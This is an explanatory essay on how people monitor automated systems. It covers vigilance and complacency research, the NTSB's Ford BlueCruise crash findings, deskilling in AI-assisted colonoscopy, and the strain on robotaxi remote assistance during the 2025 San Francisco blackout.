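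In 1971, Frankenhaeuser and colleagues compared two three-hour tasks. In one, people responded to a stream of lights and sounds with buttons, levers and pedals, and in the other they only watched for a light to become brighter. Levels of adrenaline and noradrenaline, two stress hormones, rose during both tasks.

The high workload ratings suggest that watching uses up a limited capacity for attention. If boredom simply made people drowsy, a dull watch should feel easy even if they performed badly. Grier and colleagues (2003) also favour this explanation over falling alertness. The watcher has to inspect every event in case it is the rare one that matters. Harmless events come fast and irregularly on a highway, and both the speed and the irregularity make detection worse. Detection suffers at a faster rate even if the proportion of real signals stays the same, and it suffers at irregular intervals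 because the watcher can no longer rest between events.

An organisation that checks only how many faults its monitors catch can overlook how much effort they are putting in. In one study, watchers given occasional whiffs of peppermint detected more signals but found the task just as demanding and stressful. This effort is hidden because the watchers appear to be resting, so nobody plans rest breaks for them. In another study, soldiers became slower to spot targets during three hours of simulated sentry duty, and the researchers recommended shifts of an hour or less.

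### Complacency with a machine that works

Unlike Mackworth's watchers, most operators have other work that competes with monitoring for their attention. In this field, complacency means that operators check an automated system less closely than the situation requires because they have seen it work well.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated the effect in 1993 with a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine dealt with engine faults, and they had to step in whenever the routine missed one. For some participants the routine's reliability stayed constant, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of the routine's failures than the others did. When participants had only the engine to monitor, they caught failures well whether or not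 the reliability varied.

The last result suggests that complacency is largely a decision people make about where to direct their attention. Someone with three tasks gains little by checking the one that a machine has performed correctly for the past 20 minutes, so it is reasonable to focus on the other two until the machine fails.

Drivers make similar decisions. The NTSB cites several studies of Level 2 cars on real roads in which drivers used phones and other devices more, and looked away from the road for longer, while the automation was on. Some of this is deliberate misuse, such as playing a game on a phone, but drivers' minds also wander when little on the road requires their attention. Professional monitors can also become inattentive, as Uber's 2018 test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed. The NTSB judged that the San Antonio driver understood BlueCruise and its limits, so instruction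 alone had not protected him.

But he may not have known about the limit that mattered most. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current emergency braking systems to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. The owner's manual warned about vehicles without tail lights at night, but had no specific warning about stationary vehicles. The driver was therefore left to spot a stopped car on a fast road at night, which is the kind of rare event that people are worst at watching for.

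### Taking over

A driverless car in difficulty can stop and call for remote assistance, but a Level 2 car depends on its driver. Sometimes the car signals the driver to take over. In San Antonio it did not, because its sensors never registered a hazard. The driver received two alerts about his eyes, but neither warned him of a hazard.

An automatic controller can also conceal a growing problem. Bainbridge warned that it may compensate for a fault so well that nobody sees the trend until it is out of control. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of China Airlines Flight 006. In 1985, the Boeing 747 plunged 30,000 feet after reliance on the autopilot during an engine failure contributed to the pilot's disorientation.

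Before acting, the person has to rebuild situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what is going on. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* lists its elements as perception, comprehension and projection. The San Antonio driver needed to perceive a car ahead, comprehend that it was not moving, and project that he would reach it in a few seconds.

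Comprehension was the difficult step. At night, with little other traffic, the main sign that a car ahead has stopped is that its image grows. At constant speed, the size of the image is inversely proportional to the time left before impact, so it doubles between eight and four seconds before impact, again between four and two, and again between two and one. Most of the growth comes too late to be useful. The first of the driver's three last glances at the road began 3.6 seconds before impact and lasted 0.4 seconds. In that time, the Honda's image grew by only an eighth. Someone who had watched continuously would have seen far more change.

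Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether automation weakens this understanding. In their 1995 experiment, people made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had been less in control took longer to decide after the failure, and their slower decisions were associated with poorer situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working through the decisions to passively receiving them. If so, a person can look at the right display throughout and still lose track of what is happening.

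A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments to examine how these effects change with the degree of automation. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people had less situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely when a system selected actions rather than only analysing information. A designer who tests only routine operation will therefore miss them.

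Most driving researchers time a takeover until the driver first steers, brakes or takes hold of the wheel. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found an average of just under three seconds, although averages under different conditions ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Regaining control takes much longer. In a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers' steering took about 35 to 40 seconds to settle after the automation switched off. A driver can therefore have both hands on the wheel within three seconds and still be steering unsteadily half a minute later, so a carmaker that reports only the initial reaction time makes the handover look much easier than it is.

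These drivers were also in experiments, where most could expect to take over at some point. In ordinary use, drivers may go months before being asked to take over. According to Visual Expert, a website on human perception in accidents, studies almost universally find that people respond more slowly the longer the automation has been driving.

A driver who responds promptly may still have too little time to stop. Under hard braking (0.8 g), a car travelling at 74.7 mph stops in about 230 feet. When the second alert sounded, the San Antonio driver had nearly six seconds to look up, recognise the danger and brake. By the first of his last three glances, he had about a second and a half left. Horrey and Wickens found in a simulator that drivers who were steering for themselves took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond to a sudden hazard if they had looked inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds,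 and 2 seconds if they had looked inside for more than 1.6. So by that glance, the San Antonio driver could probably have slowed the car or swerved, but he was unlikely to stop in time.

### Skills that fade

People who let a machine do the work for months or years may get worse at doing it themselves, though nothing in the San Antonio investigation suggests that the driver had forgotten how to brake. Bainbridge expected an out-of-practice operator to overcorrect, making the process swing back and forth around its target, and then to be unsure whether the fault or the corrections were causing the swings.

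The most direct recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI programs can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 6-point fall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points) persisted after statistical adjustment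 for other factors.

The study was not randomised, so the fall could have had other causes, such as a difference in patients between the two periods or a decline in detection that had already begun. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over many years. The doctors may instead have lost the habit of searching actively because they had become used to the program's marks. That habit might return faster than a lost skill, but the study did not follow the doctors long enough to find out.

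In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) came close to repeating the earlier study. They followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Because their registry did not record adenomas, they counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

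| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, the estimated odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower than before, with a range of 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate was 31% lower, so the Norwegian result is evidence against a loss that large, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

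The two studies may also be compatible. AI helps most with the smallest growths, and the Norwegian measure left those out, so it could not have shown whether doctors were paying less attention to them. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the program than without it. If they had never come to depend on it, removing it would have had little effect on how many they found.

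AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists trained with AI to others trained conventionally. The AI-trained group later did better on their own, although the study had only six participants. The inexperienced Norwegians improved while they had the program, but almost none of the gain remained after its removal once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. Some of those doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase. Present evidence suggests that a loss of unaided skill is plausible but not inevitable, and it has not been measured well.

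### The 2026 recommendations on partly automated cars

The San Antonio report also covers a second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia eight days later. A Mach-E travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit two stationary cars and killed both their drivers. The Mach-E's driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone. The NTSB (2026) issued six recommendations in response to the two crashes.

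| Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for carmakers on partial automation, covering driver engagement, misuse, maximum speeds and links with other safety systems |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator | Require Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer of serious crashes |
| NHTSA | Require them to record the automation's availability, its alerts to the driver and its faults |
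| NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that adds up short distractions, distinguishes the road from a phone in front of it, and times alerts to get drivers' eyes back on the road quickly |
| Ford | Make the same changes to driver monitoring in new cars |
| Ford | Require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit speeding |

The recommendations on driver monitoring are based on the last seconds before each crash. In San Antonio, every brief glance at the road reset the timer for the next alert. During the last five seconds, the system classed the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. The NTSB estimates that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, expects cars to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within a 30-second period, and the count resets only if the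 driver looks at the road for two seconds. A car that met this standard would have warned him earlier, unless he had looked at the road for two seconds at a time.

In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking straight ahead for the last five seconds. A still image shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another person in the same position, the system classified every look at the phone as a look at the windscreen.

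Because people are poor at monitoring machines, the remedy is to have a machine monitor them. Some specialists suggested this for pilots when autopilots first arrived. The arrangement makes sense because computers do not tire, but a camera that records where drivers are looking cannot establish what they have understood. Alerts also do not guarantee a lasting change in behaviour. The San Antonio driver received two in half a minute and went back to the screen after both.

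The NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations. In 2020 it asked NHTSA and SAE International, the engineering body that defines the automation levels, to develop driver-monitoring standards together. SAE showed no interest, according to NHTSA, which has continued the research alone. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that Ford said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration" and pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol.

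### Whether automation is still safer overall

Automation that leaves people worse at handling its failures can still prevent more harm than it causes. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that randomised trials have consistently found that doctors detect more adenomas while using AI in colonoscopy. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by six percentage points when it is on, and reliance on it lowers the rate by six points when it is off. A clinic then detects more adenomas overall as long as it uses AI in more than half of its examinations. It is not yet known whether the extra detections prevent deaths, since many are of very small growths and there are no long-term studies.

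How well drivers handle failures can still matter as cars become more reliable, because drivers have less reason to watch when failures are rare. Suppose a car misses one hazard every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 95% of those misses. One hazard then gets past both every 20,000 miles. If engineers make the car ten times more reliable, but the less watchful driver catches only 60% of the misses, one hazard gets past both every 25,000 miles. That is an improvement of only a quarter for the car and driver together. If the driver caught fewer than half of the misses, the two together would do worse than before.

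These figures are invented, and only crash data can show which case is closer to the truth. A fair study would compare cars with partial automation to otherwise identical cars without it, with the same emergency braking and similar drivers on similar roads. It would count all crashes per mile, including those that happen with the automation off. Drivers tend to use automation on easy roads and may take over just before a collision, so counting only crashes with the system on would make it look safer than it is. Because BlueCruise is a subscription, Ford could activate it for a random selection of owners and compare their crashes with those of the other owners.

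In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared BMWs and Nissan Rogues that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. The cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates. The cars studied dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better, but the study does not support the claim that adding automated steering to emergency braking already makes drivers safer.

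Federal crash reports cannot settle the matter for newer cars. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving Level 2 systems, about 85% of the total, while nine other carmakers reported fewer than ten each. Much of the difference probably reflects how the companies learn of crashes. Tesla's cars usually send the information automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an owners' forum. The reports also omit the miles people drove with the automation on, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. The NTSB had earlier recommended that NHTSA make manufacturers report that mileage. In 2026 the NTSB closed that recommendation, classing NHTSA's response as unacceptable, and its new recommendations do not mention mileage.

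## Answering a driverless fleet's calls for help

Unlike a partly automated car, a robotaxi carries paying passengers with no driver to take over when it misses something. Robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles, which means that within a limited area and set of conditions, they do all the driving and can bring themselves to a safe stop without a person standing by. Their operators still employ staff in distant control rooms to advise the cars, as well as crews who go out to cars that remain stuck after getting advice.

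Waymo, the leading American operator, is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars that February. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, but when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's staff could not keep up, and firefighters, police officers and emergency dispatchers had to deal with some of the stuck cars.

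### What happens when a car cannot decide

In early 2026, seven companies described their procedures in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating them. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, likened its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The companies use different names and tools, but a request for remote assistance follows much the same course at most of them:

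1. The car's software meets something it cannot interpret with confidence, such as an unusual road closure or a traffic light without power. The car carries on, slows down or stops, depending on the situation.
2. The car sends a request to the control room, often with a question or a proposed plan.
3. A free assistant looks at the scene through the car's cameras, then answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
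4. The car's software checks the advice against what its sensors show at that moment, and follows it, delays it or rejects it.
5. If the car still cannot proceed, somebody has to go to it. This may be a company crew or a tow truck, or a police officer who needs the road clear sooner.

Motional, a robotaxi company that does this work from Las Vegas, gives the example of a car stuck in a busy pickup area. A human assistant might suggest two lane changes to get around the blockage instead of waiting for it to clear. In a Waymo video, an assistant proposed a route, but the car held back because a cyclist was about to cross it.

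Requests from Waymo's cars range from checking whether a car is clean to finding a path around an obstacle. Waymo's letter to Markey gives the average time between request and answer as "a matter of seconds", after which the human assistant returns to a pool and takes the next request from any car. The cars send some requests as an extra precaution, even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers.

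Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars between requests, so they avoid the long, uneventful monitoring that tires drivers of partly automated cars. But they start each request knowing nothing about the scene. They have a few seconds to understand a street they may never have seen, in a situation the software had trouble interpreting.

### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, a distant person steers, accelerates and brakes, which requires a continuous and almost instant view of the road. Waymo's connection has a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its staff in the United States and 250 for its staff in the Philippines. Someone driving a car from the Philippines would see the road a quarter of a second late, and each command would take another quarter of a second to arrive. At 30 mph, the car covers 22 feet in that half-second, not counting the driver's reaction time. A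 short delay matters much less when a person only advises the car, because the car's software keeps driving and checks each suggestion against the current scene.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office collected the companies' answers, including some to follow-up questions, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published in March 2026.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Length of shift |
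|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not given | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Approve the car's proposals or suggest others | 100–140, at worst 500 | 7¾ hours |
| Motional | Approve the car's proposals or suggest others | 300 to staff, 80 back | Not given |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured advice | 200 | Not given |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it | Not given | 7½ hours plus breaks |
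| Waymo | Advise | 150 (US), 250 (Philippines) | About 9 hours |
| Zoox | Advise | At worst 333 | Not given |

Tesla's staff can take control of a car only when it is stopped or nearly stopped, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or a field crew. Waymo's narrower tool moves a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it off a fast road. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. Waymo has good safety reasons for ruling out remote driving, but the policy leaves its staff with fewer ways to move a car when its software will not, so someone may have to go to the car more often.

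Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would not act on dangerous advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 suggests that this protection is incomplete. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo approaching a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo stopped, as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent its control room the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and an assistant answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the stop arms were still out.

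The Waymo had been right to stop for the bus, but it then passed illegally on human advice. There was no crash, and five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect something in the way. The Waymo had much less basis for rejecting this answer, because it had sent the question when its software could not answer it. The software's check therefore protects better against advice that would cause a collision than against a mistake about what an object is or what the law requires.

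Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December for a software update to correct how they behaved around school buses. Before the recall, its cars had illegally passed school buses in Austin at least 19 times since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

Markey's office used the January incident to criticise Waymo's overseas staffing. Waymo was the only one of the seven to employ assistants abroad. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines and hold local driving licences rather than American ones. Markey's office asked whether the assistant in the Austin case had lacked an American licence or received an out-of-date picture over a slow connection. But the NTSB had said the assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so the incident is not a reason to keep the work in the United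 States, though there may be other good reasons, such as data protection.

### How many cars one person can help

Researchers who study teams of robots use the term fan-out for the number of machines that one person can look after. The usual formula is

fan-out = (time a vehicle runs unaided ÷ time per intervention) + 1.

If each car runs for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of help, one assistant can support 60 cars by giving each a minute per hour.

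A company with 3,000 such cars needs 50 assistants working without pause. Waymo's 70 could manage this with 20 to spare. If each car needs help twice an hour, the fan-out falls to 30 and the fleet needs 100 assistants. Each minute, 100 minutes of work arrive for 70 people, so the backlog grows by 30 requests. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next to join them will wait more than four minutes.

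The backlog would eventually level off, because a waiting car does not send another request. If each car needs help after 29 minutes of unaided driving, the queue settles at about 900 cars, nearly a third of the fleet, each stopped for about 13 minutes. Before the request rate doubled, no car had to wait.

The request rates in this example are invented because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need help. Waymo also withheld its target ratio of assistants to cars, though 3,000 cars and 70 assistants work out to about 43 cars per assistant. The company argued that the number of requests would reveal its engineering progress to competitors and is not "material" to judging its software, since the cars resolve most requests themselves. It also said that software improvements had substantially reduced requests per mile.

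Waymo is right that a raw count would exaggerate how much the cars depend on people. A city would learn more from the number of requests an assistant has to answer, how long each takes, and how both change in bad conditions. Waymo already records request rates by city and time of day to plan its staffing. Markey's office thought frequent requests would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. The figures also have a more practical use, because without them nobody outside Waymo can calculate how close its control rooms are to being overwhelmed.

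The one trend a company has published is hard to interpret. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. This suggests that its software has become much better at getting around obstacles, but the percentages don't show whether the total number of requests fell or other problems took the obstacles' place.

### The San Francisco blackout

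On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights and some mobile networks went out, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which put Waymo's fleet in the city at about 1,000 cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, that just over 800 of them entered the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m.

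Waymo had designed its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But a car might also ask an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, explains that the company introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and that they had worked well in smaller power cuts. During the blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and requests for confirmation arrived faster than the assistants could answer them. Some of the cars stood still at junctions while they waited, adding to the congestion.

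At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that the cars had handled the early part of the blackout but that problems grew as the blackout continued into the evening. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, said instead that problems with the cars began "almost immediately". Waymo had also relied on the electricity company's estimates of when power would return, which were too optimistic. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the mayor asked Waymo's chief executive to take the cars off the streets. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or recalling them to its depots.

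Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that when California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, asked Waymo in January how many cars had stalled, a company representative said the number was a trade secret. After a judge reprimanded the company, it reported in a filing 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, crews had to retrieve it.

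This figure counts stops, though many reports described it as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo had about 800 cars in the area, so the average was about two long stops per car. The cars made roughly one long stop for every four or five dark signals they crossed, which is frequent for a procedure that Waymo described as occasional.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) summarised the consequences reported at the hearing. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

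City dispatchers trying to get cars moved called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo said the surge in requests from the cars had also delayed its answers to the hotline. So the overload that left cars blocking the road made it harder for the fire department to get help moving them.

### When failures happen together

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure". He was right in the sense that the cars did what Waymo had programmed them to do. But having a car check with a person at a dark junction was also a software decision, and it created the demand that the control rooms could not meet.

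When one traffic light fails, a few cars request the check and each waits a few seconds. A blackout makes every car in the area request it at about the same time, and an average over ordinary days doesn't show how much work that creates.

In the invented fleet of 3,000 cars, each car needs one minute of help an hour. If the requests are independent, the number of busy assistants will vary around 50 with a standard deviation of about 7, and will hardly ever exceed 70. But if 800 cars drive into a blackout and each needs a one-minute check every five minutes, they will produce 160 minutes of work each minute, while the other 2,200 still produce about 37. The company will then need almost 200 assistants, and unless it gives some requests priority, cars in cities with no blackout will have to wait too.

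Independent requests are easier to staff for in a larger fleet, because random variations partly cancel out. To cover a peak three standard deviations above the average, the company needs 21 spare assistants on top of 50 for 3,000 cars, or 42% more. For 20,000 cars, it needs about 55 on top of 333, or 16% more. A company that staffed for random variation alone would therefore keep proportionally fewer people in reserve as its fleet grew, and would be less prepared for a blackout.

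Poor queue management can make an overload worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suspected that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could produce "spiraling delays" beyond those a staff shortage would cause. Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Helping the second car in such a line achieves nothing until someone has helped the first, but a queue that treats each car separately does not account for this. Smith was speculating, and he also considered that the cars might have rejected everything the assistants suggested. Waymo's later account supports the queue explanation.

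Smith also raised an objection about what counts as a safe stop. A Level 4 car that cannot continue is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as parking at the side of the road. In Smith's view, a car that simply pauses in a lane of traffic until somebody answers arguably belongs at Level 3, the category for cars that still depend on a person to respond. The distinction affects how quickly someone must answer. A car that can always park out of the way can wait 20 minutes for advice, inconveniencing only its passenger, but a car stopped in a junction needs an answer almost at once.

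Companies can also reduce the number of calls for help. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, offers fewer robotaxis, calls in more staff or transfers work to another centre. Withdrawing a fleet works best before a queue of requests has formed. Waymo eventually withdrew its cars in San Francisco, but by then many had to pass more junctions with failed traffic lights on the way to a depot.

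Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars ask for help. It updated the whole fleet to receive information about regional power cuts, so that cars can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also revised its plans for power cuts, gave its hotline staff more training, began ranking problems by urgency and, it says, improved its ability to add staff during large incidents. The update should help a great deal in the next blackout, but it will help less in an earthquake, which might bring down buildings and mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and would produce questions that nobody had anticipated.

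After the hearing, Myrna Melgar, who chaired it, told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that Waymo's support was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. The blackout suggests that the same is true of any service staffed for its average load.

### Police officers and firefighters

Ideally, a company's own crews would go to every car that its assistants could not get moving. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks handled 62 of the retrievals during the blackout, and that first responders moved two cars. The count of two leaves out the 31 phone calls, the time on hold and the work emergency crews did to get around cars that nobody had moved yet.

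Patrick Rabbitt, deputy chief of operations at the San Francisco Fire Department, told the hearing that firefighters' usual procedure is to phone Waymo and ask for someone to move the car remotely. Sometimes they cannot get through, or the remote staff cannot move the car, and the firefighters move it themselves. Carroll said that responders had become "default roadside assistance" for the cars, and warned that this could delay help for people in life-threatening situations. These responders are acting as human partners to the robotaxis, though no robotaxi company employs them.

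The day before the hearing, a police officer in Austin had done the same job during a mass shooting. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reconstructs the incident from a bystander's video. A Waymo picking up a passenger tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, in front of an ambulance. An officer scanned a code on the car's side to contact Waymo and got into the driver's seat about 30 seconds later. It took almost another minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car into a nearby garage. Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance found another route, and the police said the delay had no serious consequences.

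The procedure worked roughly as Waymo had planned, and the officer had to follow it during a mass shooting. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. This training is valuable and probably saved time in Austin, but it is also work that police and fire departments have to fit in among their other duties.

Driverless fleets also need help outside emergencies. In a CNN investigation summarised by SFist, a San Francisco news site, city officials said that police often have to help with stalled robotaxis. Waymo also asks the police to check on passengers who do not get out at the end of a ride, some of whom turn out to be drunk and asleep. A taxi driver would normally wake them. Hardly anyone would think of this as part of driving, so it is easy to overlook when designing a car to replace the driver. Waymo told CNN that it had cut its emergency calls about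 passengers by more than half.

Smith calls the responders' work a public subsidy for developing and running the vehicles. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo's representatives agreed with the city that the company relies too much on first responders to remove its disabled cars. They also mentioned alternatives, such as paying workers from delivery companies like DoorDash to help stalled cars. That would take some work away from the fire department, but someone would still have to go out to the car.

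### Crashes avoided and roads blocked

Waymo's strongest argument is its crash record. The company reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. For San Francisco alone, it reports 88% fewer. These are Waymo's own comparisons, but the differences are large, and each serious crash avoided also spares an ambulance crew and a police officer a call.

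The crash record doesn't include the 40-minute delay to the ambulance, because no collision took place. A fair account of joint performance would count both crashes and delays, along with the hours that assistants, roadside crews and responders spend on the cars, but nobody has published one. Waymo told CNN that the incidents make up a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, which is true, and in normal conditions the crashes it prevents may well outweigh the roads it blocks. The balance is different in a citywide emergency, because few serious crashes would have happened in those hours anyway and blocking a fire engine can do more harm than usual.

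Human drivers block ambulances too, but a driver who sees a fire engine behind them can usually improvise, perhaps by mounting the kerb or following a firefighter's shouted instructions. In Austin, bystanders shouted at the Waymo to go, with no effect.

### New rules for robotaxi support

San Francisco cannot regulate robotaxis because that power belongs to the state. A 2024 California law, AB 1777, requires operators to have a phone line, from July 2026, that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. The law also covers electronic requests from responders to keep cars out of an emergency area. At the March hearing he had called for, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the 30-second limit with the 53 minutes a dispatcher had spent on hold. California has also begun to let police issue citations to the companies, since the cars have no driver to ticket.

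The hotline rule covers calls from responders, not requests from the cars, so a company could answer every call within 30 seconds and still have hundreds of cars waiting for advice. The rule should still shorten that wait somewhat, because a company that has to answer promptly in a blackout must either keep more staff in reserve or reduce how much help the cars need.

Texas introduced new regulations after its own incidents. They require robotaxi operators to have a licence and an emergency response plan, and strengthen the state's oversight of their fleets, according to EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews (*Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026).

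The federal government has mostly relied on pressure. After publishing his findings, Markey asked NHTSA, the road safety regulator, to investigate remote assistance and said he was working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. No federal standard specifies how many assistants a fleet must have, how quickly they must answer or how much connection delay is acceptable. Markey's office emphasized the differences in delay between companies, but the research it cites on the danger of a 300-millisecond delay concerns remote driving rather than remote assistance. The cars in San Francisco stood still for minutes because nobody was free to answer, so a faster connection would not have helped.

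On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency rejected the defence that such situations are too unusual to design for, writing that "[e]mergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" It summoned the developers to meetings by the end of the month and threatened enforcement against those that did not deal with serious safety problems.

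The regulator's letter treats the problem as a shortcoming in the vehicles and sets no requirements for remote staff or retrieval crews. Better detection of fire engines would reduce the work left to responders, but it would not have shortened the queue in the blackout. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the letter, says the agency has begun drafting national standards for how well automated vehicles must drive and its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. Either could eventually cover remote support.

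### From 3,000 cars to 20,000

Waymo's cars still meet situations their developers did not foresee. In 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several drove into floodwater, and suspended motorway rides in the Bay Area and three other places after a car reportedly drove through roadworks. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described the pattern in August, when Waymo operated in 15 American cities, up from six in February.

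By October Waymo had 4,000 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) says that Waymo wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio of 43 cars to each assistant, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 assistants on duty at any time. Waymo expects to need fewer assistants per car because it expects the cars to send fewer requests per mile. If it kept only 70 on duty, and they worked without a pause, each car could have one minute of help every four hours and 46 minutes.

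The software may well become good enough for that on an ordinary day, but a city planning for a blackout needs to know how many more people the company can bring in within the first half hour and how many crews it can send to the streets. Supervisors asked Waymo about staffing in March. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, said the company had hired more people to handle surges but could not say how many.

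## Sorting true alerts from false ones in hospitals

Hospitals also use software that alerts staff to patients who may need help, but most of its alerts are for patients who turn out not to need it. The best-studied programs predict sepsis, a condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops, so an early warning could be very valuable.

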